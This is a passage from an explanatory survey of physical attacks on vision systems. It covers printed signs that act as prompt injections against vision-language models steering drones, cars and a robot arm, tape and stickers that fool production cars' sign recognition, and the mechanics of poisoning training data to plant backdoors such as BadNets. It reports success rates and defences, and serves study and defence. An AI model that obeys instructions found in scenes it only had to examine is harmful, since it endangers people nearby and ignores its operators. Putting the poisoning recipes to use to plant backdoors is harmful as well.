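where f_v converts the image I and f_t converts the operator's written request p into the same kind of numbers, and the language model f_l produces the answer y from both. A sign in the scene enters through f_v and the operator's request through f_t. Nothing in the formula makes the language model treat the sign as a description and only the request as an order. Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in material the model was only supposed to examine, and in a physical prompt injection that material is an object in front of the camera.

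Burbano and colleagues tried this on three tasks. In the first, a drone must make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, and the attacker puts a sign on the crowded one. In the second, a driving program called DriveLM has the model answer a series of questions about six camera pictures and then choose an action. The attacker wants an unsafe choice, such as driving on while pedestrians cross. In the third, a drone program called CloudTrack searches for a police car, and the attacker puts lettering on a civilian car. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight InternVL2.5 8B. The attack was black-box, but the attacker knew the operator's prompt.

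The team looked for the sign that solves

$$\max_{\pi} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{I}\big(f(p,\, g(I_i; \pi)),\; y_i^t\big)$$

Here π is a choice of wording and colours, g pastes the sign into picture I_i, f is the model, and y_i^t is the answer the attacker wants. 𝓘 is 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 if it doesn't, so the sum counts the pictures in which the sign works. Like EOT, this sum favours signs that work in many views, but it requires no gradient. A second language model proposed up to ten phrases. The search then tried random combinations of phrase and colours, kept the best, and drew the next batch mostly from combinations similar to those.

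| Task | Model | New pictures, no sign | Pictures used in the search, with sign | New pictures, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| | InternVL | 21.9% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Drone search | GPT-4o | 0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| | InternVL | 15.0% | 92.5% | 66.5% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| | InternVL | 33.1% | 54.7% | 51.3% |

The signs for GPT-4o worked about as well on new pictures as on the old ones. InternVL gave the attacker's answer in a third of the new driving pictures with no sign at all, so there the sign added only 18 percentage points. (The paper's introduction claims up to 95.5% for the drone search, which is higher than anything in its table of results.)

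As with printed images, signs designed for one view worked less well on others. When the team optimised a separate landing sign for each picture, success on GPT-4o rose to 84.4% on those pictures but fell to 48.4% on new ones. They also ran the landing task in a flight simulator, where the drone acted on the model's choice. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but with a sign it landed on the hazardous roof in 92% of runs.

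### Wording, colour and placement

To separate the effects of wording and colour, Burbano and colleagues optimised one without the other. These are the rates for GPT-4o.

| Task | Optimised colours, other words | Phrases from the search, plain colours | Both optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 6.3% | 25.5% | 72.8% |
| Drone search | 0% | 86.5% | 92.0% |
| Driving (going ahead only) | 58.3% | 66.2% | 84.2% |

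Wording matters more than colour. For the two drone tasks, the "other words" came from an earlier attack method and almost never worked, whatever their colour. For driving, the team took a random phrase from its own list, which explains the higher rate. The team credits colour with most of the improvement in the landing task, from 25.5% to 72.8%. But the middle column seems to average over all the phrases in the list, while the last column uses the best one, so part of that gain probably comes from the choice of phrase. Colour does sometimes matter. In one driving scene, a sign failed in its first colours but worked with the same wording in slightly different ones.

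To limit the number of queries, the team did not optimise size, font or placement. Because people can read the signs, a passer-by might notice one and remove it. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in examples of the driving task, and these would be less obvious to some passers-by.

Burbano and colleagues also tried an ordinary optimised patch on the landing task. It succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the picture, and 40% of the time when it covered 64%. They ran this test on a different model, LLaVA, so the results are only roughly comparable with those for signs.

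### Signs in front of real vehicles

For the physical test, the team parked one small robotic car in front of another, so the correct command was to stop. They printed a sign and put it either on the parked car or beside the route.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the parked car | Sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

Placement made little difference for GPT-4o and somewhat more for InternVL, although two positions are too few to test its effect well. The rates appear to count the model's commands in response to photographs from the car's camera, rather than collisions. For the baseline, the team removed the signs instead of replacing them with neutral ones. In one case GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, then cited the sign as a reason to think it was safe.

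Ling, Hu and colleagues tested how much the effect of such signs depends on the camera's view (*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, 2026). They used a small ground vehicle that sent its camera images to a server, where a model chose the next movement. The attacker did not know the user's request. Overall success ranged from 80% to 98% across six models, but it depended heavily on the conditions.

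| Condition | Range across the six models |
|---|---|
| 1 m away | 81–99% |
| 3 m away | 50–89% |
| 5 m away | 5–36% |
| Straight on | 67–99% |
| 45 degrees off centre | 53–82% |
| 60 degrees off centre | 3–31% |
| Daytime | 61–100% |
| Night | 55–97% |

The attack is robust to viewing angles of up to about 45 degrees but not 60, though Ling and colleagues describe it as highly robust. Legible text survives a change of view better than a fine pixel pattern because a letter keeps its shape when the camera loses detail. It stops working when the letters get too small or too slanted to read. An attacker can make the letters bigger, which is much easier than redesigning a patch, and a vehicle driving towards a sign brings it into range. Human legibility is an imperfect measure of whether the attack will work, because in simulation, turning the text by 45 degrees lowered success on every model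 even though volunteers still rated it perfectly readable.

### Notes beside a robot arm

The most carefully controlled of these experiments involved a robot arm that sorts plastic fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed a printed note on the table, photographed the scene from above and asked a model for a plan, but the arm never moved. They tested 20 hostile notes and one neutral greeting on three models, with three table layouts, three wordings of the operator's command and ten repeats of each combination, for a total of 5,670 trials.

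The hostile notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. The neutral note never produced the wrong action, so the presence of a printed note alone did not cause the errors.

Success again depended mostly on the note's wording. Notes that looked like ordinary labels for a place or basket never worked. Notes written to look like messages from an operator, a control system or a safety procedure worked 57% to 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the operator's command. Notes that rewrote the sorting rule worked only when the operator had stated one. A more detailed command therefore made the attack easier and raised its overall success rate on Gemini from 21.3% to 41.2%.

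The models also had to explain each plan, and in 99.9% of the successful attacks, the explanation mentioned the note. This fits Shah's point about CLIP, since the models had identified the note as a note and followed it anyway.

Qwen mentioned the notes less often than GPT-4o and Gemini did, and it also rejected them more often. Samarakoon and colleagues attribute the low rate of successful attacks on Qwen to inattention, and state that it complied every time its explanation mentioned the note. This contradicts their own report that Qwen explicitly rejected the note in 20.2% of failed attacks, which is about 345 trials, against 90 successful attacks. Qwen therefore followed about one in five of the notes it mentioned, while GPT-4o followed about three in four and Gemini a little over half.

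### Defences and their costs

Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defences. The first added a line to the prompt telling the model to ignore any text in the scene. The second sent the plan back to the same model in a separate query to check it against the operator's command. The third used text-recognition software to find writing in the picture and paint over it.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
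|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Painting over text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the defences made the models worse at sorting fruit, but that job requires no reading. A robot that fetches medicines or finds shelves in a warehouse would need the labels that the third defence removes. Burbano and colleagues similarly object to filters because a car on a public road may have to obey a road worker's handwritten sign. They argue that accepting instructions only from known people might work in a home but not on a street. The attacker in the sorting test also did not try to get round the defences, for example by using lettering that the text-recognition software would miss.

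*Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 models for use in wearable devices and found that stronger reasoning did not necessarily make a model more resistant to attack. The attacks worked best when the model had to make a judgement or tell the user what to do.

These test systems gave the model more control than it would usually have in a car. Ling and colleagues note that vision-language models are still too slow for safety-critical control, and that driving systems use them mainly for supporting tasks such as describing a scene. Drones may be more like the test systems, since Burbano and colleagues say some commercial drone controllers can run off-the-shelf models like the ones they attacked.

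Other sensors and fixed rules could prevent some of the wrong actions. In the test with the parked car, a distance sensor and a rule against driving into a nearby obstacle should block the command, whatever the sign's wording. The same safeguard would not stop the drone from following the wrong car or the arm from using the wrong basket, because a distance sensor would detect no danger in either action. To catch those errors, the system would have to check the action against what the operator asked for. The second query in the sorting test did this, and GPT-4o still followed the note in 4.1% of trials.

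## Tests on complete vehicles and commercial products

When a car's detector mislabels an object, the car may still brake correctly, because other software and usually a driver also control the brakes, and either may correct the mistake in time.

### From a wrong frame to a wrong action

The detector's output usually goes to a tracker, which predicts where each detected object should appear in the next frame. If the detector misses a stop sign for a few frames, the tracker keeps the sign. Trackers typically keep an undetected object for at most three seconds, but at 30 mph a car covers 40 m in that time. Some systems keep a sign for much longer. The software may also compare the camera's reading with a map or with other sensors. A planner then chooses an action, and a controller works the brakes and steering. In most cars on sale, a driver is supposed to supervise all of this.

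The errors therefore have to come at the right moment. Wang and colleagues tested this in 2023 by feeding the detection rates they measured on real roadside signs into a driving simulator. If a detector had missed the sign in 60% of video frames at a given distance, the simulator randomly dropped 60% of its detections at that distance. The rest of the software came from working systems, including a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and a speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. The researchers tried five pairings of attack and detector, with ten runs at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph.

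The car never crossed the stop line, even though the attacks had hidden the sign from the detectors in 5% to 71% of frames, averaged over distance.

One of the five was a 2019 attack on YOLO v3 by Zhao and colleagues, which had an average success rate of 53.1%. At 30 mph, the simulated car needed about 15 m to brake. Between 15 and 20 m from the altered sign, YOLO v3 still detected it in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker registered the sign in time for the car to stop. Nearly all of the attack's successes came at distances beyond 20 m, where the car did not yet have to react.

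Dropping detections at random makes tracking easier, because real errors tend to occur in consecutive frames. This matters little when the detector finds the sign in nine frames out of ten, but it would matter for a pattern that hid the sign throughout the approach. Wang and colleagues also redesigned the attacks around the sizes at which a car's camera records the sign and the distances at which the car has to brake. This raised the violation rate from zero by around 70%, which must mean percentage points.

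### A Tesla's wipers and lanes

In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Keen Security Lab, a security team at the Chinese company Tencent, describes its tests on a Model S. The team chose two functions that relied only on cameras, the automatic wipers and lane recognition. It had broken into the car's computer to study the software, but the physical attacks did not need that access.

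To control the wipers, the car uses a network that turns the view through the windscreen into a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the glass is to be wet. The team could not compute gradients through this network, and every trial took at least a second, so they used particle swarm optimisation. This method started with 50 random noise patterns and scored each one on the car's own network. Each pattern then moved towards a mixture of its own best version so far and the best version found by any pattern. The score for one picture rose from 0.01 to 0.82, with a change that people could hardly see.

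That was a digital attack. For a physical one, the team put a screen in front of the car and optimised the displayed picture against the car's response, using a real camera in place of the simulated conditions of EOT. The resulting picture turned the wipers on in dry weather.

In a reply that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with its findings, Tesla said that a television directly in front of the windscreen is "not a real-world situation that drivers would face" and not a safety issue. It added that the automatic wiper setting was still a test version and that drivers could work the wipers by hand. Tesla's objection to the set-up is reasonable. Keen Lab suggested that an advertising screen on the back of a taxi might have the same effect, but did not describe testing one.

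The lane tests produced more serious results. The team could hide a lane marking only with patches so conspicuous that they expected a driver to notice, and they concluded that the lane recognition was robust. They suspected that Tesla had trained it on many worn and partly covered markings, and they tried to exploit this by making the car detect a lane that did not exist. A few small stickers on the road at a junction were enough. In Autosteer mode, the car treated them as a continuation of its lane and steered toward the oncoming side.

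The software filtered out false detections, kept a history of lanes and built its own map of the surroundings, but the false lane passed all of these safeguards. Keen Lab thought a car should recognise and ignore a lane that leads into oncoming traffic. It did not report the number of attempts or a success rate, so it is unclear how reliably the stickers worked.

Tesla called this "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to. InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* quotes Tesla as saying that it admired the effort but that the report did not qualify for its bug bounty, a reward for reporting security flaws. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the report "solid work", according to the South China Morning Post.

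In its reply, Tesla did not dispute that the car misread the road. Its argument relies on the driver as the safeguard, which is how the company intended people to use Autopilot. But the driver has to notice the error and steer back before meeting another car, and neither the tests nor the reply shows how often drivers would do this in time. The argument also does not apply to a car that drives unsupervised.

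### Speed limit signs on a test track

A few months later, in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, a supplier to car makers, attacked the sign recognition of a production car they did not name. They knew nothing about its software and could see only the final output, so they relied on attacks transferring from other models. They expected fewer than 5% of their signs to work.

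They trained their own classifiers on German speed limit signs and computed perturbations with EOT. A colour penalty kept the changes grey, so they looked like wear or sun damage.

Because printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been slow and expensive, the team showed about 1,500 candidates on a television and photographed them from 7 to 15 m away at various angles. They ran the photographs through a second classifier that they had not used to compute the perturbations. Each candidate's score was the share of views in which this classifier mislabelled the altered sign, counting only views in which it labelled the clean sign correctly. One sign scored 0.96 (27 of 28 views), and about 100 candidates scored above 0.9. The team manually chose which of these to print, then drove past the printed signs for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h.

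Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that worked did so on almost every lap. These signs were a small selection from 1,500 candidates, so 40% is not the success rate of a typical sign. An attacker needs only one working sign, but identifying it required a test drive.

The team counted a sign as successful if the car displayed the wrong speed limit they had chosen, or if its sign recognition froze for about a minute, which they had not expected and could not explain. If the car ignored the sign, they counted that as a failure, because they considered ignoring a suspicious sign a valid response. Anyone who wanted to hide a speed limit would count that as a success. The team recorded what the car recognised but did not test whether it changed speed.

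### Tape on a speed limit sign

McAfee, a computer security company, showed that a misread sign could affect a car's speed. In the laboratory, its researchers found stickers that made their own classifier read a 35 mph sign as 45. The classifier was otherwise hard to fool, and stickers in random places had no effect. The researchers then showed an altered sign to two 2016 Teslas with Mobileye's EyeQ3 camera system, and the cars read it as 85. They removed stickers until only a short strip of black tape on the 3 remained, and the cars still read 85.

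Fooling the commercial camera was therefore easier than fooling the laboratory model, and required no optimised pattern. Drivers of these cars could double-tap a lever to set the cruise control to the speed limit the car had read. When the tester did this, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and he braked well before it reached that speed. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reported that both cars had sped up by 50 mph, which is more than McAfee itself had reported.

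Mobileye gave several reasons for dismissing the result when it was published in February 2020. CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the altered sign could also make a person read 85. McAfee had remarked that many people who saw the sign did not realise anyone had altered it, but did not say whether they read 35 or 85, so the remark neither supports nor contradicts Mobileye's claim. A test with human readers would have shown whether people misread the sign. Even a driver who did read 85 would probably doubt it on a road where everyone else was doing 35.

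Mobileye took a similar position on projected signs. *MobilBye* (2019) describes black-box tests in which false signs misled one of the company's systems. Ars Technica's *Signs from above* reports that a drone projected a false sign for a tenth of a second, long enough for a driver-assistance system to accept it. Mobileye's executives told the outlet that this was not "spoofing", using a definition that depends on how a human would interpret the input. Although a driver may well misread a forged sign too, one that lasts a tenth of a second can fool a camera without the driver seeing it.

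The company also said that it had designed the system "to support human drivers", not for autonomous driving. But Tesla's cruise control used the camera's reading to set a speed. The driver still had to pull the lever, so safety again depended on the driver noticing that 85 was absurd.

Mobileye also said that autonomous vehicles would not rely on sensing alone, but would use other data such as crowdsourced maps. A map that recorded the limit as 35 would have exposed this error. Maps would help less with temporary signs, however, and Mobileye was describing future vehicles rather than the two that McAfee had tested.

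McAfee had told both companies about the problem in autumn 2019. Neither planned to fix it on the existing hardware, though Mobileye said newer versions dealt with it. McAfee found that a 2020 car with the latest Mobileye camera did not misread the sign, but it described its tests as very limited and its work as "highly academic at this time". The blogger brad (2020), in *Researchers fool an old Tesla into misreading a speed limit sign*, thought nobody was likely to try such an attack in the real world and that it was unlikely to be dangerous anyway.

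### Thirty tests on four cars

Fortune (2020) described the problem as a broader weakness, not specific to Tesla or Mobileye, but tests of one or two models cannot establish that. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), largely the same group that had run the simulation, set out to test the claim on four cars. The cars were 2023 and 2024 models, all from the fifteen best-selling brands in the United States. The researchers did not disclose which result belonged to which car, under an agreement with the manufacturers.

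Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, with one car doing both, so there were five functions to attack. The team chose three hiding attacks that had already transferred between research models in the physical world: the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, the 2019 method of Zhao and colleagues, and the attack from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). No code was available, so the team rebuilt all three. They computed each attack once on YOLO v5 and once on Faster R-CNN, which gave six stickered versions of each sign and 30 combinations of attack and function. They ran each combination three times.

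The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. The cars started about 50 m from the sign and drove at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the sign on its display when the driver needed it. With clean signs, every car showed the sign every time.

| Attack | Computed on | Transfer rate in the original paper | Car 1, stop sign | Car 2, stop sign | Cars 2, 3 and 4, speed limit |
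|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 18.9% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| | Faster R-CNN | | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Zhao and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 46.1% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| | Faster R-CNN | | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| *Fooling the Eyes* | YOLO v5 | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| | Faster R-CNN | | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |

Two of 30 combinations worked (6.67%), compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both were against stop sign recognition on car 2, and both worked in all three runs. The attack with the highest published transfer rate never worked, although *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* reports fooling a new 2021 vehicle.

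The average therefore describes none of the cars well. A random method used against a random function would nearly always fail, but an attacker who knew car 2's weakness could reliably hide a stop sign from it with a pattern computed on a public model. Attackers cannot easily predict from research results which method will work, since the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues had the lowest transfer rate of the three.

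Wang and colleagues made only three runs under the same conditions, which is a small sample. They explain that the light would have changed during a longer series. Their claim to cover at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023 is generous, because it counts all the sales of five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four of them.

The low speed probably also made the attacks harder. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m, compared with less than five at 25 mph. The attack has to keep the sign hidden throughout, because these systems reliably retained a sign after detecting it once.

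The team also checked the manuals and websites of the 13 brands that offered sign recognition. For 12 of them, including all those it tested, it found no mention of a source of information besides the camera. Some of these cars may have the maps Mobileye mentioned in its reply, but the manufacturers do not advertise them for sign recognition.

### Signs that a car remembers

Wang and colleagues tested how long the cars keep a sign in memory. They parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After waiting 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where the sign had been. Car 1 lost the sign from memory every time. Cars 2, 3 and 4 kept it every time and cleared it only once they had passed the spot. The team calls this spatial memorisation, because the memory ends at a place rather than after a set time.

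Such a memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to invent one. Suppose that a car takes 20 frames as it approaches, that a single detection is enough to store the sign, and that the frames are independent of each other. An attacker who hides a real sign must succeed in all 20 frames. If the chance per frame is 90%, the chance of success is

$$0.9^{20} = 0.12$$

An attacker who wants the system to detect a sign that isn't there needs to succeed in only one frame. If the chance of success per frame is 10%, the chance of failing in all 20 frames is again 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the attack succeeds about 88% of the time.

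| Success per frame | Hiding a sign from all 20 frames | Inventing a sign in at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | almost never | 18% |
| 10% | almost never | 88% |
| 50% | 0.0001% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 12% | almost always |
| 99% | 82% | almost always |

Treating the frames as independent is a simplification, as it was in the estimate by Graese and colleagues, because neighbouring frames are so similar. If all 20 frames always had the same result, hiding a sign would succeed 90% of the time and inventing one 10% of the time, the same as for a single frame. On a real approach, the success rates should fall between these and the rates for independent frames. The two attacks on car 2 hid the sign on every approach from a system with this kind of memory. That would be very unlikely if the frames were independent and the chance of hiding the sign in each frame were much below 100%.

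Wang and colleagues' own measures have the same structure, but count opportunities to store the sign instead of frames. They divide the distance d over which a detector can find a clean sign into n ranges, and measure the average success per frame in each range, f_i. At speed v, a car that needs time t to store a sign has d/(vt) opportunities. Their measures for hiding and inventing a sign are

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (f_i)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - f_i)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

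The exponent is based on an equal number of opportunities at each range. With five opportunities instead of 20, a hiding attack that works in 90% of frames succeeds 59% of the time, and an inventing attack that works in 10% of frames succeeds 41% of the time. If each works in 50% of frames, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and inventing succeeds 97% of the time.

The result depends heavily on t, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The tests showed only that one second is long enough, so the team averaged over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds. The team also assumed that the opportunities are independent, and used the share of frames in which an attack works as its chance of working for a whole opportunity.

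They then used the measure for hiding attacks to reassess the three attacks, testing each on the type of detector it had originally targeted, with printed signs up to 30 m away.

| Attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| *Fooling the Eyes* | 47.5% | 5.2% |

An attack's average success rate over a car's approach to a sign can conceal distances at which the attack rarely works. The pattern from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* hid the sign in 88.9% of frames within 5 m, but in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 m. A car that remembers the signs it detects would almost certainly detect the sign at 15 to 20 m and retain it as the car drew closer. In 2017 Lu and colleagues expected a car to be safe because it would read most frames correctly. A car with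 this kind of memory can resist a hiding attack with far fewer correct frames.

When the team ran the attacks on six other detectors, the average success per frame was 39.1%, and the estimate with memory was 12.6%, much closer to the 6.67% measured on the cars. Memory cannot fully explain the low rate on the cars, because no attack fooled car 1, which had no such memory, and the only car that any attack fooled did have it. For car 1 at least, it is more likely that the attacks did not transfer.

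A false stop sign made by the method of Zhao and colleagues had an estimated success rate of 64.2% on the six other detectors, compared with 12.4% for hiding a real one. The team did not test false signs on the four cars, so this remains a prediction. It is consistent with the result for the projected sign, which needed to appear for only a tenth of a second. Keen Lab also found it much easier to produce a false lane than to hide a real one, although lane recognition works differently. A false sign could also cause harm, for example by making a car brake without warning.

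Neither formula covers the attacks by Morgulis and colleagues and by McAfee, which made cars misread one speed limit as another. These attacks would have to work when the car is close to the sign if a later reading replaces an earlier one, or from far away if the first reading stays.

### Testing without a car

Few research groups can borrow four cars, and most test their attacks on edited images or on a handful of prints. The REAP benchmark by Hingun and others, which pastes patches onto signs in real street photographs, is a compromise between the two. For every sign, it works out the tilt from the sign's outline and the lighting from its colours. Each pixel value P of the patch then becomes

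$$P_{relit} = \alpha P + \beta$$

where β sets the brightness and α the contrast. On a sign in shade, α might be 0.4 and β 0.1. White (1) then becomes 0.5 and black (0) becomes 0.1, so the patch loses more than half of its contrast. The team checked the method against 44 pairs of photographs of real signs, with and without a printed patch.

Existing attacks failed on most of the images across three types of detector, although their success rates on simpler benchmarks had been close to 100%. Lighting and the patch's position affected the results most, and tilt somewhat less. Adversarial training stopped the attacks almost completely, with only a small loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

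REAP uses single images, so it does not include tracking or memory. But a lower success rate per frame matters much more when a car has memory. In the model with 20 independent frames, a drop from 99% to 90% per frame lowers the chance of hiding a sign in every frame from 82% to 12%.

Some researchers still use much simpler tests. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, place patches around the edge of a sign, where drivers are less likely to look than at the number or symbol in the middle. They report success rates of up to 90% and robust performance in real-world settings, and call the method viable for attacks on autonomous driving systems. They treat sign recognition as image classification and test the attack on four classifiers. Their physical tests use printed samples recorded at different distances and angles. These experiments test whether a classifier misreads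 the sign, the same step that Eykholt and colleagues tested eight years earlier.

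## How a backdoor is trained into a network

Most of the stickers researchers tried on production cars had no effect, probably because they had been computed on other models. A backdoor attacker avoids this problem because the target model itself learns to respond to a pattern the attacker chose.

### Training on clean and triggered images

A backdoor attack by poisoning has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a yellow square, and a target label, such as "speed limit".
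2. They copy some training images of other things, paste the trigger onto each copy and give it the target label.
3. They add the copies to the training set, and the developer trains the model on everything in the ordinary way.
4. Once the model is in use, the attacker puts the trigger on an object, and the model gives it the target label.

Training minimises the average loss over the whole set, which now has a clean part and a poisoned part:

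$$L(\theta) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} J(\theta, x, y) \;+\; \rho\,\frac{1}{|D_p|}\sum_{x\in D_p} J(\theta, T(x), y_t)$$

D_c is the set of clean images with their correct labels y, and D_p is the set of images the attacker altered. T adds the trigger, y_t is the target label, and ρ is the poisoning rate.

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 500 of 50,000 images, so ρ is 1%. Partway through training, the model classifies clean images well, with an average loss of 0.05, but does not respond to the trigger. It gives the target label a probability of 0.001 on each poisoned image, which is a loss of 6.91. The table compares this model with two others that fit the poisoned images, and assumes that one in ten clean images shows a speed limit sign.

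| What the model does | Clean part | Poisoned part | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the trigger | 0.99 × 0.05 | 0.01 × 6.91 | 0.119 |
| Responds to the trigger | 0.99 × 0.05 | 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.050 |
| Says "speed limit" every time | 0.99 × 6.22 | 0.01 × 0.01 | 6.158 |

In the first row, 1% of the images account for 58% of the loss. Learning the trigger removes nearly all of that loss without increasing the loss on clean images. The model could also memorise these 500 images one by one, but the trigger is a single feature that predicts the label in all of them.

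Accuracy on clean images barely changes because the network has room to learn the trigger separately. Suppose the toy classifier with weights (2, −3, 1) has a fourth pixel that is black (0) in every clean image. The fourth weight is then multiplied by 0, so it can take any value without affecting the classifier's answers on clean images. Clean images don't change this weight during training, because the slope of the loss for a weight is proportional to the pixel's value. Only poisoned images, in which the pixel is white (1), change it. If training on them moves the weight to −6, a stop sign that scored 0.5 scores −5.5 with the trigger, and the probability of "stop sign" drops from 0.62 to 0.004.

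Real networks don't keep a weight free for each possible trigger, but they have far more weights than most tasks need. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, cite a 2021 analysis by Manoj and Blum of how much backdoor data a model can memorise. It found that linear models with surplus parameters can memorise more and are easier to attack. (This Wang is not the one who tested altered signs on cars.)

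### BadNets

Gu and colleagues started with MNIST digits and a network that was 99.5% accurate. Their simplest trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which they had checked was always dark in ordinary images. They trained a network for each of the 90 possible pairs of true digit and target digit, for example to classify every triggered 1 as a 5. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases it fell. On triggered digits, the networks failed to output the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time.

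In a harder version, the network was trained to label each triggered digit as the next one up, so it had to recognise the digit as well as the trigger. It did this for over 99% of triggered digits and made slightly fewer errors on clean ones than a network trained without the backdoor. Some filters in its first layer responded specifically to the trigger. The attack worked with a poisoning rate of 10%, though the team sometimes had to adjust training settings such as the step size, which an attacker who supplies only data could not do.

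They then backdoored Faster R-CNN using 8,612 images of US stop, speed limit and warning signs. As triggers, they pasted pictures about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the signs, scaling each picture to match its sign.

| Trigger | Accuracy on clean signs | Triggered stop signs labelled "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
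| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

With the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. This drop is not visible in the averages, but a user who checked each type of sign separately might have noticed it.

A second version of the attack was meant to make the network give a random wrong label to any sign with the trigger. The backdoored network correctly labelled only 1.3% of signs with a yellow square. The clean network correctly labelled 82.0% of signs with the same square, so the square hid very little of the sign.

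In a physical test, the team stuck an ordinary yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the sign a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. The test used only one photograph, and later researchers tested everyday objects as triggers much more thoroughly. Unlike the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, the note needed no optimisation. Lu and colleagues had expected detectors to be protected against adversarial patterns because they find their own bounding boxes, but this did not protect the detector against the note. It had trained on triggers of many sizes in many positions.

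The team then tested whether a backdoor would survive retraining for a new task. They retrained the US network on clean images of Swedish signs, replacing its last three layers and leaving the earlier ones unchanged. Three groups of neurons in those earlier layers had responded only to the trigger, and they still did after retraining. The team also made stronger versions of the backdoor by multiplying the input weights of these neurons before retraining.

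| Starting point for the Swedish network | Clean signs labelled correctly | Triggered signs labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, trigger neurons × 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, trigger neurons × 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The unmodified backdoor therefore survived in a weak form. It caused more errors, but the attacker could no longer choose which wrong label the network gave. The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract is for the version with the weights multiplied by 20, and matches the gap between 70.2% and 45.1%. That version was also 4.4 points less accurate on clean signs than the honest network, but a user would notice this only with an honest network to compare it to.

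### A few dozen poisoned examples

There is less written skepticism about backdoors than about physical attacks. Lu and colleagues wrote two papers arguing that altered signs would not fool a car. The clearest early criticism of backdoors comes from researchers who went on to propose stronger ones and had a reason to stress the weaknesses of earlier methods. A blogger who summarized *BadNets* in October 2017 accepted the threat without question.

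Chen, Liu and colleagues (not the ShapeShifter team) made the most direct criticism in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017). They called the attack of Gu and colleagues "less realistic in practice" because the attacker controls both the model and its training data. They argued that such access would be expensive to get and that the backdoor might not survive retraining. They also called earlier poisoning attacks impractical for deep learning because these typically needed a large share of the training set, for example 20%, or 120,000 images in a set of 600,000.

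They assume an attacker who knows nothing about the model or the rest of the training data and can add only a few images, as a dishonest member of a data collection team might. They tested the attack on face recognition, with about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. Without poisoning, the network was 97.83% accurate. They counted an attack as successful only if the network's confidence in the target person was above 0.85.

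In the simplest attack, the trigger is an entire photograph. The team took a picture of one person, made five copies with slight random noise and labelled them as someone else. In all ten repeats, the network gave the wrong name to the photograph and to every new noisy copy. This backdoor is narrow, though. The noise changed each pixel by at most 5 on the 0-to-255 scale, far less than printing and scanning alone changed pixels in Sharif and colleagues' work. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether a new photograph of the same person would trigger the backdoor.

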